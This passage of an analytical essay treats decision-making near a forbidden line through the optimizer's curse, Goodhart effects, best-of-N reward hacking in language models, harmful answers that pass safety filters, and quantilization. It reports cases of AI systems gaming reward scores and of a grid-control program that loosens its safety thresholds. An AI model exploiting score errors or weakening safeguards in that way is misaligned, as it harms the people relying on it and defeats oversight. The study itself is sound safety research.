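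Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen option is overrated by half a unit on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

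The safety distances worked out earlier need no correction for the curse, because in those examples the agent knew where every act was and was unsure only about the position of a single line.

She can bring the curse back by choosing among estimates of the line itself. Suppose she asks ten advisers where the line is, and each gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 10. On average, the most lenient estimate will put the line about 15 units too far out. She stays 27 units back in the base example, so relying on that estimate would use up more than half of her safety distance.

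### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how options of this kind usually turn out. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

*αV* + (1 − *α*)*m*, where *α* = 1 / (1 + (*s*/*τ*)²).

Here *V* is the original estimate, *m* is the centre of the prior, *s* is the standard deviation of the errors and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true values. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards *m*, and it pulls noisier estimates more strongly.

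*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, applies the formula to simulated charities. The number of lives saved per million dollars has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 across charities. If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50, *α* is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, *α* is 0.2, and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

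In one simulation, titotal mixed 15 easy-to-evaluate charities with 15 hard-to-evaluate ones. The charity with the highest raw estimate was hard to evaluate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the hard-to-evaluate charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. After shrinkage, the evaluator picked an easy-to-evaluate charity 90% of the time and was right in about 75% of cases. So when some estimates are less reliable than others, the optimizer's curse affects the choice as well as the forecast. Similarly, the act that looks safest near a forbidden line may well be one the agent knows little about.

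In the example of the 100 acts, the true positions don't vary, so *τ* and *α* are both zero. An agent who knew this would ignore her estimates and conclude that every act was one unit past the line. Suppose instead that the true positions are centred one unit past the line with a standard deviation of 1. The act that looks safest now appears to be about 2.5 units inside. Shrinkage halves its distance from the centre, which puts it about 0.8 units inside, the true average for such acts. Taken at face value, the estimate gives the act about a 0.5% chance of crossing the line, so a probability cap of 1% would allow it. The corrected chance is about 14%.

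### Why a well-informed agent is not disappointed

The number of options doesn't appear in the shrinkage formula. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, describes an example by the statistician Stephen Senn, in which a drug company tests a set of compounds and looks at the one with the best result. If the true effects have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 4, the company should expect that compound's effect to be a fifth of the measured one. It doesn't matter whether it was the best of two or the best of a thousand. (The best of a thousand will have a higher measured effect, so cutting it to a fifth takes away more.)

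Yekutieli also quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who explains that a Bayesian's conclusions about a quantity already reflect all the data, so they are the same whether she chose that quantity before or after seeing the data.

An estimate is unbiased if, for a given true value, it is right on average. But when the agent chooses, she knows the estimate and not the true value, so she needs the average true value of acts with estimates like this one. Smith and Winkler call this proper conditioning, in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If her prior is sound, each act's corrected estimate equals this average, whatever results she sees. She then won't be disappointed on average, however she uses those results to choose among the acts.

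This is a strong reply in defense of weighing expected wrongness. If she uses a properly corrected chance of crossing the line, searching through more acts gives her no reason to add a further safety margin. The same holds if she caps that chance at, say, 1%. Fewer than 1% of the acts she chooses will then cross the line in the long run, however many alternatives she considers each time.

She also has to know how the evidence reached her. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for website experiments. A company that tests many changes and launches the successful ones can use ordinary shrinkage to estimate how much each launched change helped. But if it tests a single change many times and keeps only the tests with good results, it also has to correct for the missing tests. Similarly, if a hospital commissioned ten reviews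 of the same blood draw and showed the doctor only the favourable ones, she would have to correct for the missing reviews to avoid being misled.

### When the prior is wrong

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the distributions come from. The next table shows how much these distributions matter. The 100 acts are again centred one unit past the line with a standard deviation of 1, and the best-looking one is actually about 0.8 units inside the line on average. In each row, the agent has different beliefs about the acts.

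| What the agent believes about the acts | Where she thinks the best-looking act is | Chance she gives to its crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she takes estimates at face value) | 2.5 inside | 0.5% |
| Centred 1 past the line, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 0.8 inside | 14% |
| Centred 1 past the line, standard deviation 3 | 2.2 inside | 1% |
| Centred 1 inside the line, standard deviation 1 | 1.8 inside | 0.6% |
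| Centred 1 past the line, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.3 past | 74% |

If she thinks the acts vary three times as much as they do, shrinkage removes only about a fifth of the overestimate. The remaining error grows as she considers more acts: she would place the best-looking one about 0.9 units too far inside the line with ten acts, and 1.4 with 100. If she thinks the acts vary too little, she passes up an act that is probably permissible.

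According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid blamed poorly chosen priors, not Bayesian updating, for the trouble that selection can cause. This doesn't help an agent who can't tell whether her prior is good. As titotal points out, an evaluator sees only estimates of charities' effects, which mix true differences with errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is real. Partly for this reason, the charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't correct explicitly for the curse. But it does multiply its estimates for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from a single experiment.

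Mudd and colleagues try to make shrinkage less dependent on the prior by applying less of it to extreme results. If the true effects and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, ordinary shrinkage towards zero turns an estimate of 10 into 5, while their method turns it into about 9.6. This makes sense if enormous effects are more common than a bell curve would suggest, but if enormous errors are more common, the method barely corrects the estimates that most need correcting. This is a serious risk for someone near a forbidden line, because an act that looks extraordinarily safe may be one she has badly misjudged.

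### Margins that fail where the optimizer looks

An agent without a reliable prior could measure her errors on acts whose true positions she can find out, then keep a margin from the line large enough to cover most of those errors. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method can fail.

In some engineering problems, a design has to meet a requirement that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, every junction in a water network needs a minimum pressure, and finding the pressure takes a slow simulation. Engineers train a quick model on some simulated designs and have an optimizer look for the cheapest design that the model accepts. To allow for the model's errors, they can add a margin using conformal prediction. They run the simulation on a fresh random sample of designs, record how much the model overestimated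 the pressure in each, and set a margin that covers, say, 90% of those errors.

In Thind and colleagues' tests on two simulated chemical plants, such margins covered about 90% of random designs, as intended, but in the worst run they covered only 17% of the designs that the optimizer returned. In another test, which included a water network, the optimizer's choices broke the requirement 37% to 51% of the time without a margin. Adding the margin lowered these rates by about two percentage points at most.

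In a simple example, each act is a point in a square, with coordinates *u* and *v* between 0 and 1, and it is permissible if *u* + *v* is at most 1. The model leaves out *u* and accepts any act with *v* at most 1, so its error is *u*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the square. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points, and with that margin the model accepts only acts with *v* at most 0.1.

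Suppose an optimizer maximizes *v* and also favors a large *u*. It picks the corner where *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.1. The sum there is 1.1, so the act is forbidden. With a margin of 0.99, it picks the corner where *v* is 0.01, and the sum is still more than 1. Every choice this optimizer makes is forbidden, although the margin covers 99% of random points. With the same margin, an optimizer that favors a small *u* always picks a permissible corner. So we can't tell from the coverage figure alone how often the chosen acts will be forbidden.

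In this example, the model has no random noise. It is wrong in the same places every time, and the optimizer's objective happens to lead it there. Thind and colleagues prove that reweighting, a common way to correct a mismatch between a sample and the cases of interest, doesn't work here. Reweighting gives more weight to the sample points that resemble those cases, but the optimizer's choices often lie exactly on the edge of the region the model allows, where a random point has no chance of landing.

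Covering 99% of random designs instead of 90% protected the optimizer's choices for one type of model, but made them about 20% to 26% worse by the optimizer's own measure. For the other type, coverage was still too low.

Thind and colleagues' remedy, Selected-Risk Calibration, tests the margin on the designs the optimizer chooses. They draw 300 random objectives, such as different prices for materials, let the optimizer choose a design for each, and run the full simulation on all 300 designs. If at most 19 designs break the requirement, they certify that the optimizer will break it no more than 12% of the time on objectives of the same kind. The threshold is strict enough that the chance of wrongly certifying any of the 40 margins in the study was at most 5%. They also tried 30 of the margins on new objectives. With the 22 margins that had passed, the optimizer's designs broke the requirement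 at most 5% of the time, and with the 8 that had failed, they broke it between 13% and 20% of the time.

A more elaborate correction, also fitted to the errors at the optimizer's choices, had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons with other methods, when all were adjusted to give up the same amount of value. But at the smallest budget, 42% of its designs for one of the chemical plants still broke the requirement. In such a case the certification test would reject the margin, and the engineer would be left without one.

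### Holding back in proportion to the error

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the least reliable estimate, so it wastes value everywhere else. A margin proportional to the estimated error can avoid this waste, but Thind and colleagues' results show that it is only as good as the error estimate. The table gives the percentage of chosen designs that broke the requirement at the largest budget they tested.

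| Rule | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin everywhere | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Margin scaled to a learned estimate of the error (C-MICL) | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Locally weighted margin | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| Correction fitted to the optimizer's choices | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The C-MICL margin did worse than a uniform one on all three problems, including at the smaller budgets. The locally weighted margin did well only on the water network, where the underlying model was much more accurate. Thind and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors there were small enough for a simple rescaling to deal with most of them.

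A proportional margin can be too small even when an agent knows the exact size of her errors. Suppose again that the acts are centred one unit past the line with a standard deviation of 1, and that she wants at most a 1% chance of crossing. Under a proportional rule, she would hold back 2.33 standard errors.

| Standard error of the estimate | Distance under the proportional rule | Distance needed for a 1% chance |
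|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 14.4 |

Doubling the error from 1 to 2 more than triples the distance she needs. She learns little from a very noisy estimate, so she has to rely on her knowledge that most acts of this kind cross the line.

A proportional rule can also be too cautious. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, study planning problems where one class of methods keeps a margin equal to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, large enough to guarantee safety. The resulting plans are several percent worse than they need to be. Dumouchelle and colleagues instead generate many plans with different multiples and test each on many simulated scenarios. Picking the best plan that passes brings back the optimizer's curse, so one version of their method corrects for the number of candidates. In every setting,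 the method's plans were on average within 0.04% of the best known without the correction and within 0.64% with it. Every corrected plan met the safety requirement in testing.

That correction is easy to make because a computer can generate as many scenarios as the planner wants. But some systems have to be safe from the first trial, such as a controller that learns to run a real machine. One family of methods tries only settings that a statistical model predicts to be safe, with a margin for the model's uncertainty. The margin depends on an assumed limit on how irregular the machine's behaviour can be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that the method can easily choose unsafe settings if this limit is too low, and can stop exploring if it is too high. The paper also argues that engineers currently have no way to work out the right limit from what they normally know about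 a machine.

### Who checks the answers?

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that picking the boldest policy that still looks safe tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated. All the methods that measure errors need some cases whose true status can be checked. Thind and colleagues use a simulator, while Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues calibrate with records from an older policy known to be safe, which show which of its actions broke the rules.

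*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the doctor's. The aim is for a new treatment to be no worse for each patient than the standard one would have been. Nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment she didn't get, but researchers can estimate it from the recorded results of other patients who got the standard treatment.

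The doctor choosing among volunteers can do something similar for blood volume. She could measure it in a sample of the people she would have chosen, see how much she had overestimated it, and correct for that. This deals with the errors that differ between volunteers, which are the ones that cause the curse when a single line applies to all of them.

She has no such check on her moral estimates. When she compares different kinds of act, each with its own line, she may misjudge each line separately, and the act that looks safest will tend to be one she has judged too leniently. To measure that tendency, she would need to know whether the acts she chose were wrong, but nothing observable happens when she crosses the cutoff. She knows the status only of clear cases, such as the 1 ml draw and the 5,000 ml draw, and her judgement may be perfect on those and still be badly off at 600 ml.

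## When stronger search pushes an agent to the line or past it

Suppose a hospital gets a better laboratory, which makes each 100 ml of blood more useful, and a computer that can compare a million possible procedures instead of a hundred. The hospital is now better at finding benefits, so it may go closer to the line than before, or cross it, even though the line hasn't moved.

Some of this would happen even if the hospital never made a mistake. When an agent weighs benefits against risk, larger benefits justify more risk, and large enough benefits outweigh a fixed penalty. Mistakes add a separate danger, because an agent who considers more options is more likely to find a forbidden one that looks permissible.

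### When each step is worth more

In the base example, the agent stops at 73 when each unit is worth 1 and crossing the line is a wrong of size 1,000. The table shows what happens as the units become more valuable. The last column gives the position beyond which continuing and accepting the full penalty is worth more than stopping.

| Benefit per unit | Stops at | Chance of having crossed | Going on is better beyond |
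|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 0.3% | 1,070 |
| 5 | 80 | 2.1% | 275 |
| 10 | 83 | 4.8% | 179 |
| 20 | 88 | 12% | 132 |
| 30 | 92 | 23% | 117 |
| 40 | nowhere | – | – |

The safety distance shrinks slowly at first. Making each unit ten times as valuable moves the agent only about 10 units closer to the centre. But the distance reaches zero when *b* equals *K*/(*σ*√(2π)), about 40 here, and for any larger *b* she has no stopping point.

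If *K* correctly measures how bad crossing the line is, the doctor is right to accept more risk for more benefit. The result is still uncomfortable, because she may run a greater risk of taking too much blood from a patient when the laboratory improves, even though taking too much would wrong him just as much as before.

A probability cap avoids this because it doesn't loosen as benefits grow, but it also doesn't tighten as they shrink. If each unit is worth 0.01, an agent who weighs expected wrongness stops at 59. An agent with a 1% cap still goes to 77, accepting 10 units of expected wrongness for less than one unit of benefit.

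A graduated penalty acts like a cap that loosens as benefits grow. A penalty with a slope of 100 gives the agent no reason to stop once each unit is worth 100.

### When the benefits outgrow the penalty

The last column of the table matters only if acts that far along the scale exist. The doctor will never face one, because nobody has enough blood. But someone who can expand an activity almost without limit, or compare a great many plans, may well reach a point where the benefits exceed *K*.

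Suppose an agent considers *N* plans that are all certain to be over the line, with benefits that vary at random. She will prefer the best plan to stopping at 73 if that plan is worth more than about 1,070. How many plans she has to consider before she finds one worth that much depends on the upper tail of the distribution of benefits.

If the benefits follow a bell curve, the largest benefit found grows very slowly as the agent searches more options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest of *N* draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean, and approaches that figure as *N* increases.

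A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. In the version with index 2, the chance that a plan is worth more than *y* is 1/*y*², for any *y* above 1. Among *N* plans, the expected number worth more than *y* is therefore *N*/*y*². This falls to one when *y* is √*N*, so the best plan is worth roughly √*N*. (Its average is larger, about 1.77√*N*, because a few searches turn up something enormous.)

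| Plans considered | Average best, bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 10) | Average best, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 1,770 |
| 100,000,000 | 57 | 17,700 |

The Pareto average passes 1,000 at about 320,000 plans and 1,070 at about 364,000. Under the bell curve, the agent would need so many plans that the number has almost 2,500 digits. If the value of every plan is capped below *K*, the benefits never outweigh the penalty. These cases correspond to the three types of behaviour that are possible for the largest of many draws, according to a theorem in statistics. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this theorem to the answers of language models.

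Crossing the line for a large enough benefit may not be a mistake. An agent who sincerely thinks that crossing is exactly as bad as losing 1,000 units should cross for a benefit of 1,100. But she probably arrived at 1,000 by asking how much benefit would justify a 1% chance of crossing, which meant thinking about benefits of around 10. A stronger search finds options with far larger wrongs and benefits than she had in mind, and the figure may not reflect what she believes about those.

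With a graduated penalty that is steeper than the benefit, she can't gain by going further past the line. At a slope of 100, acting at 1,070 has a wrongness of about 97,000 and a benefit of only 1,070. But if a search found a plan with a benefit of 1,000 that was only one unit over the line, its wrongness would be 100, so she would take it. A probability cap rules out both acts, because she is practically certain that the first crosses the line and certain that the second does.

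### What errors do as the search grows

So far the agent has known which acts cross the line, or the exact probability that each one does. If she has to estimate where each act lies, the best-looking one is usually worse than it looks, which is called the optimizer's curse. With a hundred acts to choose from, this makes her choice somewhat less safe, but she still does better than someone who picks at random. Does that remain true if she chooses from a million?

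*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the answer depends on the tail of the errors. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In the paper's model, each option's score is its true value plus an error, and the agent takes options whose scores are above a threshold that rises without limit.

If the errors are independent of the true values and have light tails, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen options also rises without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value falls back to the average of all options, the same as if the agent had chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues count a tail as heavy if it thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. This definition includes Student's *t* distribution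 but not the Laplace distribution.

When errors are light-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from a high true value combined with a fairly large error. But if errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error can produce the whole score, so the score is almost no evidence about the true value.

The earlier example, in which acts are centred one unit past the line and both positions and errors have a standard deviation of 1, shows how large the difference is. If the errors follow a bell curve, the longer search helps, because the true position of the best-looking of a million acts is about 2.4 units inside the line on average, compared with 0.8 for the best-looking of a hundred. If the errors follow Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, the best-looking of a million typically appears to be dozens of units inside the line, but its true position is about 0.9 units past it on average,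 hardly better than an act picked at random.

An agent who knew about the heavy tail would not choose that act. By Bayes' rule, an act that appears two units inside the line is about half a unit inside on average, which makes it safer than one that appears 60 units inside. A long search does her no harm, because she can discard implausibly high scores. It is dangerous for an agent who assumes that a higher score is always better, or who wrongly assumes light tails.

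### Errors that depend on the option

Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of true values, which they think is often false in practice. In their counterexample, true values follow a bell curve, and scores are exactly right except for options of middling value, which get errors that average zero. As the threshold rises, more and more of the chosen options are middling ones whose errors raised their scores, and the average true value of the chosen options falls back to the overall average. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value, so even together these properties don't prevent the fall.

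In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They show that the harm can be unlimited if the thickness of the error's tail varies with the true value. The highest scores then come from the options with the most extreme errors, and if those are the worst options, the search selects them.

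Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true values. They find that if the two together follow a bell curve, and the true values vary more than the errors, the average true value of the chosen options keeps rising as the score is pushed up. But they also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur on options of low value. Pushing up the score then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So to judge how dangerous her errors are, an agent has to know which options the large ones tend to occur on, as well as how heavy the tail is.

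*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies true values that have a ceiling. Permissibility fits this case because we can score it as 1 for yes and 0 for no. As the search gets longer, the true value of the chosen option approaches the ceiling if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, but eventually returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

Laplace errors give a result in between, where the chance that the chosen act is permissible levels off as the search grows. Suppose 16% of acts are permissible and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.7. A very high score multiplies the odds that an act is permissible by about 7.4, and even higher scores don't multiply them any further. However many acts the agent considers, the one she picks has at most about a 58% chance of being permissible. With enough searching she would meet a cap of 50% on the chance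 of crossing the line, but no amount of searching would meet a cap of 10%.

Gui and colleagues also find that bell-curve errors can leave an agent worse off than random choice if options with low true values have the largest errors. This seems a real possibility near a moral line. People have thought much less about strange acts than about ordinary ones, so a search for strange acts will tend to find those whose position relative to the line they judge least accurately. This is a reason to worry about errors even in someone who judges ordinary acts very well.

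### Forbidden options that get through a filter

An agent often checks for permissibility first and then looks for the best option among those that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this procedure in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The agent draws *N* options at random, discards those a filter rejects, and takes the highest-scoring one left. The filter occasionally admits a forbidden option.

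One might expect the chance of choosing a forbidden option to match the share of forbidden options among those admitted. It can be far higher. Suppose 1% of the options drawn are forbidden, pass the filter and also score higher than any permissible option. The agent then picks a forbidden one whenever she draws at least one of these, which has probability

1 − 0.99*ᴺ*.

This probability is 63% for 100 options and 99% for 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that it tends to 1 if the scores of the forbidden options that pass have the heavier tail. Their proof requires a threshold, rising with *N*, such that the expected number of permissible options above it goes to zero while the expected number of forbidden ones grows without limit.

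A more accurate filter only delays this. If the share of such options is 1 in 10,000, the agent reaches 63% at 10,000 options instead of 100. Wachi and colleagues show that the result holds however small the average errors of the filter and the scores are. So the agent can't use a test of average accuracy to work out how long a search is safe.

In the simulation, 39% of options were permissible and passed the filter, 1% were forbidden and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The forbidden ones were worth less on average, but their scores varied five times as much. The chosen option was forbidden 2.3% of the time when there was one option and 99.96% of the time when there were 8,192.

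The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and generated 256 answers to each. They screened the answers with a safety model and picked the one that a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is) scored highest. The share of chosen answers that a separate classifier judged harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256.

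Replacing the reward model while keeping the answers and the filter the same lowered the share to 6.8%. At 256 candidates, prompts for which no safe answer passed the filter contributed only 1.6 percentage points under either reward model. Nearly all the rest came from harmful answers that outscored the best safe one, which contributed 11.7 points under the first reward model and 5.3 under the second. Whether searching made things worse therefore depended on how the scores ranked the answers that passed. The favourable result covers searches of up to 256 candidates, and the share might not stay low in a longer search.

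### Which tail wins

Yano and colleagues treat the same problem as a race between two groups. Their groups are correct and incorrect answers, but the mathematics is the same for permissible and forbidden acts. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The permissible acts score higher on average by *g*, while the forbidden ones have a standard deviation that is larger by *s*. The best score in each group is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln *n*) of its standard deviations, so the forbidden group catches up when

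*g* = *s*√(2 ln *n*).

Solving for *n* gives the turnover point:

*n* = e^(*g*²/(2*s*²)).

Looking at more acts improves the choice at first, because the higher average of the permissible acts matters more than the wider spread of the forbidden ones. Once the search is long enough, the spread matters more, and further searching makes the choice worse.

The turnover point is extremely sensitive to the two differences. When *g* is 1, it is about 3,000 options if *s* is 0.25 but only about 7 if *s* is 0.5. An agent that is slightly wrong about the spreads could therefore misjudge the safe length of a search by a factor of hundreds. The formula also ignores how common each group is. For Wachi and colleagues' simulation, it would give a turnover point between one and two options, but forbidden options were so rare there that the actual turnover came only after a few hundred.

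Yano and colleagues tested several reward models on 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, the pattern that produces a turnover. A heavy tail does no harm here if it belongs to the correct answers, so the tails for correct and incorrect answers need to be examined separately.

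Other evidence is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, although their search couldn't cover every possible text and might have missed the extremes. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six combinations, all involving the same programming test. Such failures therefore seem uncommon at the lengths of search measured so far.

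All these results concern options drawn independently at random. A planner that uses the scores of earlier options to decide where to look next may reach the errors sooner. Wachi and colleagues think this is likely but haven't measured it.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

One remedy is to limit how far the agent's choices depart from some reference distribution, such as the way careful people already act. For example, when developers train a language model to earn a high reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice has become.

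Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting a policy's divergence from the original policy doesn't work if the errors in the score have a heavy tail. A policy can then have as high an average score and as small a divergence as one likes, with hardly any gain in true value. It does this by choosing options with gigantic errors on very rare occasions.

Suppose the errors follow the standard Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. Errors above 1,000 normally occur about once in 900 million choices. If the agent raises their frequency to 1 in 100, her average score rises by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15. If she instead makes errors above a million occur once in 100,000 choices, she gets about the same gain at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a rise of 15 from errors alone would need a divergence of at least 37.5.

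Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in many cases the divergence and the score would both grow instead, and that the true value might grow too. They mention that a ceiling on scores would also prevent the problem. But where the true values have a heavy tail, a ceiling hides real differences. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

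Wachi and colleagues use a stricter measure, the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and then subtracts one. In the example above, it is about 90,000 for the first policy and 90 million for the second, so a limit on it rules out both. They prove that if a share *κ* of the reference choices that pass the filter are forbidden, an agent whose χ² divergence is at most *D* chooses a forbidden option with probability at most

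*κ* + √(*D*·*κ*(1 − *κ*)),

however many options she considers. With *κ* at 1% and *D* at 1, that is about 11%.

The bound may be much higher than the actual risk, but it can't fall below the share of forbidden options that the filter already lets through. When the scores are good, an agent who limits her use of them can also lose safety as well as benefit. With the better of the two reward models, Wachi and colleagues' cautious method chose a harmful answer 8.7% of the time at 256 candidates, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score.

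### Choosing at random among the better options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method she called quantilizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the problem it addresses. An agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market gives no weight to whether it causes a crash, and a powerful enough search might find a strategy that causes one. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to its reference probability, instead of always taking the best option.

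No option then becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. If ordinary practice crosses the line once in 1,000 acts, an agent who quantilizes over the top 10% crosses it at most once in 100. This bound holds for any errors in her scores, without assumptions about tails or independence.

Taking the best of ten random options has the same guarantee, because it makes no option more than ten times as likely. But its average result is lower, at about the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a random choice from the top tenth. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any method with a given limit on how many times more likely it can make any option.

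The agent can choose *q* by weighing expected wrongness as before. Suppose the benefits, measured from the average of ordinary practice, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that ordinary practice crosses the line once in 1,000 acts and that *K* is 1,000.

| Chooses at random from the top | Average benefit | Greatest chance of crossing | Net value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
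| 100% | 0 | 0.1% | −1.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 14.0 | 0.5% | 9.0 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 1% | 7.5 |
| 1% | 26.7 | 10% | −73.3 |

She does best by choosing from about the top fifth. But she then gives up most of what a strong search could offer, since the best of a million options would be worth about 49 if the benefits were real. Quantilizing helps little when someone needs an act far better than anything people ordinarily do.

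The guarantee from quantilizing also depends on the reference distribution. If ordinary practice crosses the line a tenth of the time, quantilizing over the top 10% guarantees nothing. When crossing the line gives no signal, nobody can count how often this happens, so the agent has to rely on her credences about where the line is. If common practice is wrong, she will copy the error. As with a probability cap, independent risks add up over many acts.

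### Looking at fewer options

The simplest remedy is to stop searching sooner. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to do so. They consider an AI system that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes. In one example, a program runs an electricity grid with the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a catastrophic blackout.

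Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impossibly large amount of information about what they want, while a system that acts at random is harmless. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: even with little information, some goal pursued with limited force does better than acting without any information. The law guarantees that a suitable amount of force exists but doesn't specify the amount. The argument for catastrophe relies on the assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about most others, which is too pessimistic where moral judgements carry over from one case to another.

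An agent could find the right amount of search by experiment. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as *N* grows, the true value of the chosen option rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. If so, an agent can increase *N* until the true value starts to fall, and stop there. Gui and colleagues prove a more qualified claim, that the true value changes direction no more often as *N* grows than it does as one moves up the ranking by score. It could therefore change direction several times if the scores are good in some ranges and bad in others.

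Gui and colleagues also tested limits of this kind. They used half the data to choose a limit on *N* and the other half to check it. In the six combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over always taking the best of 32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was less than one point.

A search limit that works in tests is no evidence that a longer search would be safe. Suppose only the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 options are bad. A search through 256 options has about a 2.5% chance of reaching one, so a test of that size will probably miss a problem that a search through 10,000 options would probably run into.

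El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective an agent can be, based on the correlation between score and true value. If the errors have thick tails, they warn against selecting more narrowly than the top half when the correlation is 0.9, or the top 14% when it is 0.99. If the errors follow a bell curve, the limit at a correlation of 0.99 is roughly the top one in 50 billion. The correlation is therefore almost useless as a guide unless the agent also knows how thick the tails are.

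Goldilocks' Law gives no figure, but all the other limits rely on cases whose true value someone can check, at least to estimate a correlation. At a silent cutoff, only the obvious cases can be checked. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need checked cases. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the group with the higher average as the correct answers, and stops the search when the other group is about to overtake it. On problems where longer searches reduced accuracy, the rule did better than a full search and used fewer answers.

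Near a forbidden line, though, the rule could easily mislabel the two groups. If the scores measure benefit, and benefit increases along the scale, the forbidden acts will tend to have the higher average, so the rule will tend to label them as the good group. If their scores also vary more, each additional act considered makes a bad choice more likely, but with the groups mislabeled, the rule never stops the search.
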